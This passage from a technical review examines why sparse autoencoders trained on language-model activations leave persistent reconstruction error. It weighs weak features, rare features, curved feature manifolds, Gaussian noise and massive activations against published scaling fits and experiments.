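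The same study suggests that SAEs for real language models can also reconstruct well without finding the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while keeping each latent's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or above. These SAEs explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for unrestricted ones. Each latent could still turn by up to 37 degrees, but in thousands of dimensions, most features start out almost perpendicular to every latent, so that isn't enough to reach them.

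*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic benchmark. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and about 34 features are active at a time. Some features are correlated, and many form hierarchies in which a specific feature, such as "poodle", can appear only with a more general one, such as "dog". The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, because a real SAE would also have fewer latents than features.

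The best SAE reached an F1 score of about 0.88 at identifying when its features were active. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of appearances detected, and 1 is perfect.) Linear classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained the information and it was easy to read along the right direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore blame the design and training of SAEs. Weakness can't explain the gap, because the features were strong, with an amplitude of about √(768/34) = 4.8 times the background spread.

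They also varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the same number of features. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap between features, which lowers a/τ from about 6.7 to 2.7. As the overlap increased, the explained variance fell for every type of SAE except Matching Pursuit. This SAE chooses its latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before looking for the latent that best matches what remains. Matching Pursuit's explained variance rose, but its latents matched the true features less well and its F1 score fell.

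Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that Matching Pursuit overfits the noise from overlapping features. We should expect this if false readings can remove more error than true features do. A method that is better at choosing latents will find more coincidental matches, and these will improve its reconstruction even though they don't reflect true features.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) provides the most direct evidence about weakness. Its experiments divided synthetic features into a strong half and a weak half, and both of its training methods had difficulty learning the weak half. The method that divides the latents into groups still learned a fair portion of the weak features, even when their relative occurrence was below 0.1. Stronger features also needed fewer latents. These results fit the selection argument, but they don't isolate the effect of weakness because occurrence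 varied along with strength. A cleaner test would give every feature the same frequency and vary only the amplitude, including values well below τ.

### What more data changes

If SAEs miss features because those features are rare, more training data should help. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. They counted a latent as matched if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of the same latent in the 500-million-token run.

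For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of matched latents rose from 2.2% at 5 million training tokens to 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million. For a standard SAE with an activation penalty, it rose from 28.4% to 47.3%. At these smaller budgets, reconstruction was already close to that of SAEs trained on 500 million tokens, so an SAE's reconstruction can be good long before its directions settle.

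Rarity probably explains part of this. A feature that appears on one token in a million occurs about five times in the smallest dataset and 500 times in the largest. But the comparison is with another SAE, which may have missed or distorted the true features. The SAEs also seem to have started from the same random weights, so some of their agreement may come from that. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the latents have the same index in both dictionaries, even though one of those two pairs has a similarity below 0.2.

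The experiment provides little evidence about weak features. Detecting a feature with p = 0.0001 and a = τ takes about 5 billion tokens even when its direction is known, ten times as many as the largest run used. At these data sizes, agreement between SAEs can't be evidence that either has found such features.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data will eventually learn the same features as one trained on all of it. One of the theorem's conditions is that every dictionary with the lowest expected loss contains the same features. A Gaussian background with equal variance in every direction violates this condition, because rotating the whole dictionary leaves the expected loss unchanged. If the background is nearly Gaussian, one dictionary may have a slightly lower expected loss than its rotations, but the difference could be too small for training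 to find that dictionary.

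## Why does the error stop shrinking as dictionaries grow?

An SAE's error falls more and more slowly as the dictionary gets wider, but nobody has shown that it stops falling. A curve that levels off at a constant fits the measurements well, but so does one that keeps falling very slowly. A nearly Gaussian sum of weak features would flatten the curve this way, and so would curved features or unfinished training. The flattening is therefore weak evidence for premise 5, that missed features account for the persistent error.

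### A power law plus a constant

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many widths on GPT-2 small and on models from the GPT-4 series. They scaled the reconstruction error so that always predicting the mean activation would score 1. If the error followed a simple power law in the number of latents n, it would form a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. The measured errors bend away from such a line, and adding a constant B improved the fit substantially:

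error = A × n^(−α) + B

The constant B was unexpected because an SAE only has to copy its input. Language models have a similar constant in their scaling laws, but theirs arises because text is partly unpredictable. If an SAE had latents pointing in every possible direction, a single active latent could reconstruct any token's activation vector. B therefore can't be a lower limit on the error at every width, although it may hold at every width that is practical to train.

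For GPT-4, the fit also includes the number of active latents, k:

α = 0.017 + 0.042 × ln k

B = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 × ln k)

With k = 32, the constant B is 0.20. For an SAE with 16 million latents, the power-law term is 0.10, so B makes up two thirds of the predicted error.

Engels and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and found that one part of the error hardly changes with width. They estimated the fraction of variance unexplained as 0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317), where n is the number of latents. This gives 31% for 16,000 latents and 22% for a million, and the constant accounts for 18.6 percentage points of each. Shi and colleagues caution that the constant is an extrapolation beyond the measured widths and doesn't prove that any error is irreducible.

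### Gaussian noise as the extreme case

Gao and colleagues tentatively suggest in an appendix that activations contain components with a range of structure, and that the error from less structured components falls more slowly as dictionary width grows. At the extreme, some of the activations could be pure Gaussian noise.

To see how an SAE would handle Gaussian noise, researchers trained SAEs with k = 32 on random 768-dimensional Gaussian data. The error fell with dictionary size n as n^(−0.04), compared with about n^(−0.26) for GPT-2 small, whose activations have a similar dimension. At these rates, making the dictionary a hundred times wider leaves 83% of the error for the Gaussian data and 30% for GPT-2.

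A counting argument explains why the decline is so slow. Any particular set of k latents can exactly reconstruct only the vectors in a k-dimensional subspace. For a Gaussian vector to lie so close to this subspace that only a fraction D of its variance is left over, its other d − k coordinates must all be small. The probability of this shrinks roughly as D^((d−k)/2). A dictionary of n latents offers at most n^k sets to choose from, so a typical vector will have a good match only if n^k × D^((d−k)/2) is at least about 1. This gives

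D ≥ roughly n^(−2k/(d−k))

For d = 768 and k = 32, the exponent is −0.087, about twice the measured rate. An SAE probably falls short of the bound because its encoder picks all k latents at once and can't search through combinations. For d = 4,000 and k = 60, the exponent is only −0.03, so a dictionary a hundred times wider would still leave about 87% of the error. If the sum of weak features in a real layer is nearly Gaussian and spreads over most of the layer's dimensions, an SAE's error on that sum will look almost constant as the dictionary grows.

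Such a slow decline is very hard to distinguish from a true constant. Suppose we replace the constant in the Gemma fit with a component that shrinks as n^(−0.04) and adjust the other term to compensate. With m as the width in multiples of 16,384, the curve

0.252 × m^(−0.04) + 0.059 × m^(−0.55)

stays within 0.3% of the original fit at every width from 16,000 to a million latents. The two curves separate only at much larger widths, and even with 100 million latents they predict errors of 17.8% and 19.4%.

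The Gaussian experiment shows how noise would affect the curve, but not whether GPT-2's activations contain any noise or whether such noise would consist of features. It also doesn't show how much of the slow decline comes from the Gaussian shape and how much from the number of dimensions the data fill. A better control would use Gaussian data with the same covariance matrix as GPT-2's activations, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

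Two other observations by Gao and colleagues fit the idea that many small features contribute to the error, but rare, strong features would explain them equally well. They found that tokens later in a passage are harder to reconstruct, and they think this is because more features are present there. They also found that larger language models need larger SAEs to reach the same error, and that widening the SAE reduces the error more slowly than it does for smaller models.

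### What a long tail of features predicts

The error could also shrink slowly because the features' variances fall off slowly, whether or not the unlearned features act like Gaussian noise. Suppose an SAE learns features in order of variance, largest first, using one latent for each, and the i-th feature contributes variance proportional to i^(−1.1). A dictionary with N latents then leaves unexplained variance proportional to N^(−0.1). Making the dictionary 100 times wider would still leave 63% of that variance unexplained (100^(−0.1) ≈ 0.63).

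Over a limited range of widths, this slow tail can look like a floor. The error can also stop falling if the features beyond some point are too weak for the SAE to select at any width. The table shows the share of variance left unexplained for the Gemma fit, for a slow tail, and for the same tail when the SAE can't learn any features beyond the first million.

| Latents | Constant floor (Gemma fit) | Slow tail | Slow tail, unlearnable after 1 million features |
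|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 33% | 38% | 38% |
| 1 million | 22% | 24% | 24% |
| 100 million | 19% | 15% | 24% |
| 10 billion | 19% | 9% | 24% |

The three columns look alike up to a million latents, which is as wide as the Gemma SAEs go. (The slow tail assumes an endless list of features. With a finite list, the error would eventually fall faster.)

A single slow tail doesn't match the Gemma fit perfectly, because it removes the same fraction of the error each time the dictionary doubles, while the fitted curve flattens. A pure power law that matches the curve at 16,000 and a million latents is about 4% too high in the middle. Repeated measurements could detect that difference, but the 0.3% difference for the near-Gaussian component is probably too small to detect.

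We also can't tell from the tail's exponent whether its features are weak or rare, because either property would give them a small variance. In the model by Michaud and colleagues, features differ only in frequency, and the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)). The error then falls as N^(−α), entirely because later features are rarer.

Nobody knows the true value of α. Michaud and colleagues offer the scaling exponents of language models as a speculative guide, and published estimates of these include 0.07 and 0.34. An SAE a hundred times wider would still have 21% of the error if α is 0.34, and 72% if α is 0.07, a decline slow enough that the error could easily seem to have reached a floor.

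Michaud and colleagues also sorted the latents of two Gemma SAEs by how often they fire. Between the 100th and the 10,000th latent, the frequencies fall with exponents of −0.74 and −0.57. They take this to suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7, but their formula sets the exponent equal to −(1 + α), so −0.57 gives an α of −0.43. With that α, the total frequency would grow without limit as the list got longer. The decline must therefore become steeper somewhere beyond the measured range, so these latents are weak evidence about the tail.

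We can't distinguish a floor from an unlearnable tail by varying width alone, but varying the number of active latents, k, might help. Raising k lets an SAE select weaker contributions, so some of an unlearnable tail should become learnable. In the GPT-4 fit, raising k from 32 to 128 lowers the constant B by 11%. For comparison, if an SAE with perpendicular latents used all k active latents to reconstruct a Gaussian vector in 4,000 dimensions, the same change would lower the error by about 14%. The fit is therefore compatible with a Gaussian background, but more active latents should reduce the error under almost any explanation.

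A more direct test would be to check what the added latents represent. If there is a slow tail of rare features, wider dictionaries should keep producing latents for new and increasingly specific properties. If the remaining features are too weak to select, the added latents should mostly fit chance patterns in the background. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw something similar in synthetic data, where the SAE with the best reconstruction improved its score partly by fitting overlap between features.

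### Curved features that absorb latents

Language models arrange the months of the year around a circle, one of the curved features that Michaud and colleagues call feature manifolds. An SAE can represent the circle with a few latents that span its plane, or tile it with many latents that each cover a short arc. Michaud and colleagues worry that SAEs will use new latents to tile manifolds more finely instead of representing new features.

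Their model treats training as a problem of dividing N latents among the features. If feature i gets nᵢ latents, its remaining loss is nᵢ^(−β), so a small β means that more tiling continues to help a little. The best division depends on how β compares with α, the exponent of the frequency tail:

- If α < β, the loss falls as N^(−α) and the number of features found grows in proportion to N.
- If β < α, the loss falls as N^(−β) and the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

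With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, making an SAE a hundred times wider reduces its loss only to 79% of the original and finds only 25 times as many features. Because the model assumes that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces, it includes no interference or Gaussian background, and the slow decline comes from tiling alone.

Whether real features behave like this depends on their shape. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from the surfaces of spheres. For spheres in six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05 and the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents. But when the points' distance from the centre also varied, between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off after about two latents per dimension. Features in a language model probably vary in intensity, which would make them like the second, harmless case. Michaud and colleagues regard this as probably the strongest argument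 against their own worry.

Tiling should produce clusters of latents that point in nearly the same direction, because they cover neighbouring parts of a small surface. Missing weak features would not produce such clusters. Michaud and colleagues found few near-parallel latents in SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, which is evidence against large-scale tiling. In some of these SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. The researchers checked these neighbours in one SAE and found that all of them were dead, meaning that they never fired in a sample of more than 250 million tokens.

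Later work makes that evidence less conclusive. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and Rager, 2026) finds that SAEs often mix the two solutions, with some latents spanning the whole manifold and others covering parts of it. This mixing, which the paper calls dilution, makes a manifold hard to recognise from individual latents. According to Shi and colleagues, the same study found that five SAE designs for Llama 3.1 8B levelled off only far beyond the number of dimensions each manifold occupies. Real manifolds may therefore absorb more latents than the toy experiments with varying intensity suggest.

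### Geometry that differs between layers

Curvature could also affect a layer's activations as a whole. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) treat each layer's activations as points near a curved surface. They estimate how strongly the surface bends and its intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a point can move locally. A few active latents can match the plane that touches the surface at a point, but the surface curves away from that plane, and the gap becomes reconstruction error.

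Zaher and colleagues analysed 844 published SAEs covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Most layers had SAEs of only two widths, too few to fit an error floor, but three layers in each model had up to seven. In both models, the fitted floors of these three layers rank in the same order as their curvature and their intrinsic dimension. The floors would match a given order by chance one time in six in one model, and one time in 36 in both. Zaher and colleagues call this evidence suggestive.

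They also fitted a power law without a constant to every layer. In held-out blocks of layers, curvature and intrinsic dimension together explained 83% of the variance in how steeply the error fell for the smaller model and 96% for the larger. Formulas that used only a layer's depth explained at most 18%.

These slopes partly reflect the floor. At the three layers of the 2B model with enough dictionary widths, the slope fell from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature increased, mainly because the layers with more curvature have higher floors. When the fit included a constant, the power-law exponent was almost the same at all three layers, between 0.38 and 0.40.

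To separate the effects of intrinsic dimension and curvature, Zaher and colleagues generated 150 synthetic surfaces in 128 dimensions, with intrinsic dimensions from 4 to 16 and varying curvature. They then trained SAEs with k = 32 and up to 4,096 latents on these surfaces. Among the curved surfaces with at least seven intrinsic dimensions, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell. Curvature alone explained 51% of the variation in the error at the largest width. The SAEs reconstructed 13 flat surfaces almost exactly. The data contained no noise or weak features, so curvature alone can produce error that persists over a range of widths.

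It is less clear that curvature explains the floors in Gemma, because noise can also raise the curvature estimate. For each activation vector, Zaher and colleagues take its 30 nearest neighbours and measure how much of their variance lies outside a fixed number of principal directions, about 20 at the layers with fitted floors. They repeat this with 200 neighbours and use the increase as the measure of curvature. Curvature produces an increase because a larger neighbourhood on a bent surface departs further from a plane. Noise produces one because 30 points span at most 30 dimensions, so 20 directions capture most of their variance even if the points are pure noise, while 20 directions capture much less of the variance of 200 noisy points. For Gaussian noise in several thousand dimensions, a rough calculation gives an increase of about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, with no curvature.

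A layer with a larger background of weak features would therefore appear more curved and have a higher error floor. Zaher and colleagues discuss Gao's Gaussian noise and attribute its effect entirely to intrinsic dimension, because a Gaussian cloud is flat. The cloud is flat, but it still raises the estimated curvature. Applying the same estimator to Gaussian data with each layer's covariance would show how much of the measured curvature is real. Another test would compare the errors of neighbouring activation vectors. Curvature should give close neighbours similar errors, whereas a background of weak features should give them largely unrelated errors unless the tokens share many of those features.

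The shape of the curve doesn't settle the question either. Zaher and colleagues compared the constant with three alternatives, including a second power law, using a criterion that rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. The constant scored best at five of the six layers. But a second power law needs an extra parameter, so the constant scores better whenever the two fit about equally well, as they do for the Gemma curve above.

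Zaher and colleagues also argue that curvature would leave some error even with infinitely many latents, because k active latents always span a flat subspace. This conflicts with Gao and colleagues' observation that an infinitely wide SAE could have a latent pointing at every activation vector. In their conclusion, Zaher and colleagues are more cautious and describe a residual that extra width "reduces only slowly" over trainable widths.

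Part of the flattening in Gemma may come from insufficient training. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE with n latents needs to converge grows roughly as n^0.65 for GPT-4. The Gemma SAEs with 16,000 latents trained on 4 billion tokens, so by this rule those with a million latents would need about 60 billion, but they trained on only 16 billion. Undertraining raises the error of the widest SAEs, which makes the curve look as if it has reached a floor.

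Gao and colleagues trained the SAEs used in their fit until the error stopped improving, so stopping training too early can't explain the constant in that fit. Training can still settle on a poor solution, as it did on the synthetic data of Korznikov and colleagues. Their SAEs left 29% of the variance unexplained even though the data had no weak features or curvature, but part of that error comes from samples with more active features than the SAE had active latents.

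### Massive activations

The last rival concerns how researchers measure the error. It is the distortion that Delisle and Tan found in the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) when a few enormous values, known as massive activations, dominate one direction. If that direction carries a share w of the variance, the FVU splits into two parts:

FVU = w × FVU along the direction + (1 − w) × FVU outside it

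SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, and error along it contributed less than 0.3% of the total. The reported FVU is therefore about (1 − w) times the FVU outside that direction, where w is the direction's share of the variance. For GPT-2, w is 0.97, so the FVU outside the direction is about 33 times the reported value.

This distortion can't easily create a floor, though it can hide one. The share w depends on the activations, not the SAE, so it stays the same as the dictionary grows. As long as the first term is negligible, the distortion multiplies the power law and the constant by the same factor, which leaves the shape of the curve unchanged.

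This imbalance also barely affects the published fits. Gao and colleagues remove most of it by rescaling every activation vector to length one before training. When Delisle and Tan examined their GPT-2 SAEs, the FVU outside the dominant direction was 10.9 times the total FVU with the original activations, but only 1.03 times with the rescaled ones. For the Gemma SAEs that Engels and colleagues and Zaher and colleagues used, the ratio is typically between 1.02 and 1.05.

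Massive activations do harm reconstruction in another way, by using up active latents. On tokens with massive activations, SAEs for three of the models used about 63 of their 64 active latents on features that partly point along the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan removed this direction before training and added it back afterwards. This reduced the error outside that direction by 33.9% in Qwen 2.5 7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models.

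If weak features caused most of the error, removing one direction out of thousands would barely change it. Most models fit this prediction, but in Qwen a single direction made a large difference. Even so, the standard SAEs left 12% to 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Nearly all of these SAEs had only four latents per dimension, so the experiments don't show how much of this variance a much wider dictionary would recover.

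## Does measured SAE error look like a sum of weak features?

Measured SAE error could be a sum of weak features, but only if the number of active features changes with context. Rare, strong features that the SAE has missed would explain most of the measurements about as well. The most detailed measurements come from Engels and colleagues, who tried to predict the error from the activation vector. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether the error is Gaussian.

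### The part that a linear map predicts

Engels and colleagues studied published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, which SAEs reconstruct more easily. This left about 247,000 activation vectors. They used 150,000 to fit their predictions and the other 97,000 to test them.

Their main test looks for the matrix B that makes Bx as close as possible to the error x − x̂. They call Bx the linear error and whatever remains the nonlinear error:

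x − x̂ = Bx + nonlinear error

The linear map predicted 15% to 72% of the error vector's variance, depending on the SAE, so the SAEs reconstruct some parts of the activation space consistently worse than others. Shrinkage alone does not explain this. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the original vectors, but a map that only corrected for shrinkage would predict an error pointing along x, with a cosine similarity near 1, and the actual similarity was about 0.5.

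The linear map predicted less of the error for wider SAEs and for SAEs with more active latents. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear error as a share of the variance of x stayed roughly constant as width increased. The table combines this result with the fitted curve for the total error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, for SAEs with about 60 active latents.

| Latents | Total error | Linear error | Nonlinear error | Linear share of the error |
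|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 31.1% | 18.9% | 12.2% | 61% |
| 131,000 | 25.1% | 12.9% | 12.2% | 51% |
| 1 million | 21.9% | 9.7% | 12.2% | 44% |
| No limit (extrapolated) | 18.6% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 34% |

The same pattern appeared on individual tokens, where the linear error shrank as SAEs got wider and the nonlinear error mostly did not. At some other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as SAEs grew, but few SAEs were available there.

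### Missed features can appear in both parts

Engels and colleagues explain these results by dividing the error into three parts:

error = dense part + unlearned features + introduced error

The dense part is anything in x that isn't a sparse sum of features, such as Gaussian noise, which is one of their examples. Unlearned features are those missing from the dictionary. Introduced error arises because the SAE represents even the features it has learned imperfectly. They hypothesise that the linear error consists mostly of the dense part and unlearned features, and the nonlinear error mostly of introduced error.

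Even if this is right, the split can't test the weak-feature argument, because a dense Gaussian part and an unlearned sum of weak features would both appear as linear error. Engels and colleagues propose measuring the dense part by the linear error that would remain with a dictionary of unlimited size (6.4% in the table). But that remainder would also include weak features that no SAE selects at any width, so this method would count them as dense.

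To check the method, they built activations with a known composition by treating an SAE's output as a new activation vector and passing it through the same SAE. They could then hide some latents to imitate unlearned features, add Gaussian noise to the input to imitate a dense part, and add Gaussian noise to the output to imitate introduced error. The estimated dense part correlated at 0.98 with the input noise, and the estimated introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the output noise. Each estimate correlated only weakly with the other kind of noise, at 0.10 and 0.14.

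The method can therefore detect added Gaussian noise. But the hidden features in this test were latents that an SAE had already learned, so the test doesn't show how the method behaves when there are many weak features.

The method failed in another test that came closer to that situation. Engels and colleagues generated 100,000 random vectors in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at a time, and hid some of them. They added no noise, so the visible vectors and the linear prediction together should have explained the data equally well however many vectors were hidden. Instead, the explained variance followed a parabola and was lowest when an intermediate number were hidden. They suggest this happened because random vectors lack the structure of real features.

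A short calculation reproduces the parabola. Suppose that the kept and missed features spread evenly over the same directions, and that the missed features supply a share β of the variance. Since a linear map can't tell the two groups apart, its best prediction of the missed part is βx. The prediction leaves

(1 − β) × missed part − β × kept part

which has variance (1 − β)²β + β²(1 − β) = β(1 − β). This is zero when the SAE misses nothing or everything, and it peaks at a quarter of the total variance when β is one half. Missed features can therefore produce a large nonlinear error even if the SAE introduces no error of its own.

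The same effect could explain the constant 12.2% in Gemma. Suppose the SAEs reconstruct half of the layer's variance perfectly, while the other half lies in directions where kept and missed features overlap. With 16,000 latents, the missed features supply 62% of the variance in those directions, and the nonlinear error is 0.5 × 0.62 × 0.38, or 11.8% of the total. The error would be 12.5% with 131,000 latents and 12.3% with a million, because β(1 − β) barely changes when β is close to one half. Assuming that half the variance behaves this way fits the data, but nobody has measured the actual fraction.

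Two of the paper's other results are consistent with this alternative. Engels and colleagues replaced the SAE's encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower method that selects each token's latents step by step. This reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error. If most of the nonlinear error came from choosing the wrong latents or amplitudes, choosing them better should have reduced it, although errors in the latents' directions would remain.

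They also found that a linear map of the SAE's output predicts 50% of the nonlinear error for an SAE with 16,000 latents. The calculation above gives a share of β, or about 60%. This is only weak support, because the nonlinear error contains the SAE's output by construction.

### Why the size of the error is predictable

Engels and colleagues also predicted the error's size. They looked for a single direction u, called a probe, such that u·x plus a constant approximates the squared length of the error. The probes explained 70% to 95% of the variance in squared length for most SAEs, and less in the first and last few layers.

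These results rule out the simplest version of the noise argument, in which the error is one uniform Gaussian with mean zero, the same covariance on every token, and no dependence on the rest of x. Under that version, an error vector e is exactly as likely as −e. Both have the same squared length, but their projections u·e onto a probe's direction u have opposite signs, so the product of u·e and the squared length averages to zero. The rest of x is independent of the error, so it is also uncorrelated with the squared length. A linear probe on x would therefore explain none of the variance in the error's squared length.

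Sparse features can make the size of the SAE error predictable. If the missed features are perpendicular, and each is either off or on with amplitude a in unit direction v, the squared length of their sum is the total of a² over the active features. A linear probe equal to the sum of a × v over all the features gives exactly this total. If the amplitudes instead follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1, the correlation between the probe's prediction and the squared length is about 0.90. Engels and colleagues give 0.73, apparently because of an algebra error. They tested the idea on the output of an SAE with 131,000 latents and found, as expected, that the fitted probe's overlap with each latent was close to that latent's average activation.

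This explanation works less well for an enormous number of weak features. A probe can count the active features only if it has the right overlap with every feature at once, which is impossible when random directions far outnumber the dimensions. For N equally common, independent on/off features, with K ≪ d ≪ N, the best probe explains only about d/N of the variance in squared length. For d = 4,000, this is 4% with 100,000 features and 0.0003% with 1.3 billion. A sum of so many weak features would fail the test almost as completely as a uniform Gaussian.

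Weak features can pass this test if the co-active count K varies with context and x contains information about the context. In the earlier example, where K was 50 in half of the contexts and 150 in the rest, a probe that distinguished the two kinds of context would explain about 96% of the variance in squared length. With an average K of 100, the standard deviation of K between contexts would have to be about 16 to 45 to produce the measured range of 70% to 95%. That much variation seems plausible for ordinary text, and representing the kind of text should help a language model predict the next token.

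A small SAE and a larger one tended to reconstruct the same tokens badly, which also fits this picture. But any error whose size depends on context would produce these results, even Gaussian noise that contains no features and is larger in some contexts. Larger activations overall don't explain the results, because the length of x predicted the error's size much less well than x itself did.

The nonlinear error's size was harder to predict than the linear error's. Engels and colleagues infer that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features, but its size might simply depend less on context.

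They also found that the squared length of x itself is almost perfectly predictable, which they take as encouraging for the idea that x is a sum of features. But a Gaussian with a nonzero mean can also pass this version of the test. If its variance is equal in all directions, a probe explains two thirds of the variance in squared length when the mean accounts for half of the average squared length, and 95% when the mean accounts for nine tenths. This doesn't undermine the results for the error, because training an SAE's bias pushes the average error towards zero.

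### Training new SAEs on the error

If the error contains features that an SAE can learn, a new SAE trained on the error should reconstruct it well. Engels and colleagues tested this on a Gemma 2 9B SAE with 16,000 latents, whose linear and nonlinear errors are about equal in size. They trained a new SAE on each error for about 100 million tokens. The SAE trained on the linear error had a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.54, and the one trained on the nonlinear error had an FVU of 0.59.

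The difference suggests that the two parts have somewhat different compositions, which counts slightly against the alternative above, in which both are mixtures of the same features. But the linear error is a linear transformation of x, so it contains features the original SAE had already learned as well as those it had missed. Reconstructing it well therefore doesn't necessarily mean finding new features.

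We calculated earlier that an SAE with 60 active latents can explain only about 12% to 20% of a Gaussian spread evenly over 4,000 dimensions. The new SAEs explained 46% and 41% of the two parts of the error. If they used a similar number of active latents, neither part can be an evenly spread Gaussian.

The error could still be Gaussian, with more variance in some directions than in others. If a Gaussian fills only about 600 dimensions, 60 perpendicular latents can explain 44% of its variance. The error, like the activations, is probably uneven in this way. Training the same SAEs on Gaussian data with the error's covariance would show how much of their success depends on non-Gaussian structure.

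Engels and colleagues also compared how interpretable the new latents were. A language model wrote a description of each latent from examples where it fired strongly, then used only that description to predict whether the latent would fire on other text. Latents trained on the linear error scored about five percentage points higher than those trained on the nonlinear error.

If the error is a sum of weak features, both should score low, because no short description could predict when a latent will fire on chance patterns in the background. If the new latents are clearly interpretable, at least some of the error must be stronger structure.

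But interpretability scores are a poor guide to whether a model has learned those features. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. In one type of copy, they replaced every weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. They scored latents by testing whether a language model could use a latent's description to tell if tokens were highlighted correctly. The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest models.

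The random models still receive real text, and their activations preserve some of its structure. Heap and colleagues removed that structure in a control experiment by replacing each token's input vector with fresh Gaussian noise, so the same word had a different vector every time, and scores fell almost to chance. A high score is therefore evidence that a latent responds to the text, even if it isn't evidence of learned computation.

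Latents in the later layers of the trained models did respond to a wider variety of tokens than latents in the random models, which tended to respond to one token or a few. An SAE trained on the error could likewise find many interpretable latents that track individual words. Repeating the error experiment on a randomly initialised model would show how high such latents score.

A five-point gap is also small for this type of score. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs whose directions had to stay close to their random starting points scored 0.87 for interpretability, while fully trained ones scored 0.90. The two groups also scored similarly on tests of how well single latents identify concepts (0.69 and 0.72) and of targeted edits to the model's behaviour (0.73 and 0.72).

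### Does the language model use the error?

Replacing x with its reconstruction makes a language model worse at predicting the next token. Engels and colleagues measured how much the predictions improved when they added either part of the error back. The improvement was roughly proportional to the size of the part, though perhaps slightly greater for the linear error.

If the error were noise that the model ignores, restoring it would make no difference. The result is therefore consistent with features that look like noise to a researcher but are useful to later layers. It is also consistent with mistakes made by the SAE, because adding the nonlinear error back cancels them.

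Earlier experiments tested whether the direction of the error matters. Engels and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Gurnee that SAE errors damage a model's predictions more than random changes of the same length. In follow-up work, Heimersheim, Mendel and Lee found that this gap disappeared when the random change pointed along the difference between two randomly chosen activation vectors. The errors are more harmful than noise spread evenly across all directions, but they may be no more harmful than noise with the same covariance as the activations. A sum of weak features could have such a covariance.

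### Rare features, weak features and dense signals

Training an SAE on text about a narrow subject can help distinguish features it missed because they were rare from those it missed because they were weak. A feature for a particular disease appears much more often in medical text than in general text, but there is no obvious reason for its amplitude to change. Narrowing the text should therefore help the SAE learn rare features, but do little for features whose amplitudes are too small to compete for active latents.

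In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, using the same layer of Gemma 2 9B as in the table above. These SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more of the variance than general-purpose SAEs of similar size, and many of their latents represented specific medical concepts, such as infectious mononucleosis. A linear map predicted less of their remaining error, and more of that error was nonlinear.

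This suggests that a good part of the linear error in general-purpose SAEs comes from features that are rare but strong enough to learn. However, O'Neill and colleagues trained on 49 million tokens from a dataset of about 50 million, so some of the improvement may come from fitting that dataset, including its standard question format. The result also doesn't explain the remaining error, which could still come partly from weak features.

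Theory gives some idea of which features an SAE can leave out. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) analyses SAEs with an activation penalty and derives a condition that must hold if training has reached an optimum. Applied to a rare on/off feature that sometimes appears while a given latent is off, the condition sets an upper limit on the cosine similarity between the feature's direction and the latent's:

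cosine similarity ≤ λ/a

Here λ is the strength of the penalty and a is the feature's amplitude. If a is smaller than λ, the limit is above 1, so the feature can stay in the error whatever its direction. A feature with amplitude 10λ can stay only if no such latent has a similarity above 0.1 with it. The limit on negative similarity is even looser for rare features. An optimal SAE can therefore leave out weak features more easily than strong ones.

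The condition works differently for features that only appear together with a more general one. If the dictionary has a latent for dogs, a feature for labradors never appears while that latent is off. The theory shows that the SAE can't leave the labrador feature entirely in the error, and the dog latent has to absorb some of the labrador feature's direction. Olah's coffee shops might behave the same way if their features appear only when the feature for their neighbourhood is active. Part of their contribution would then be in a known latent instead of in the error.

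The error could also contain dense signals that are neither noise nor sparse features. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. They removed the directions of these latents from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE, which learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE still learned dense latents. The dense signals are therefore a property of the model's activations, not an artifact of SAE training.

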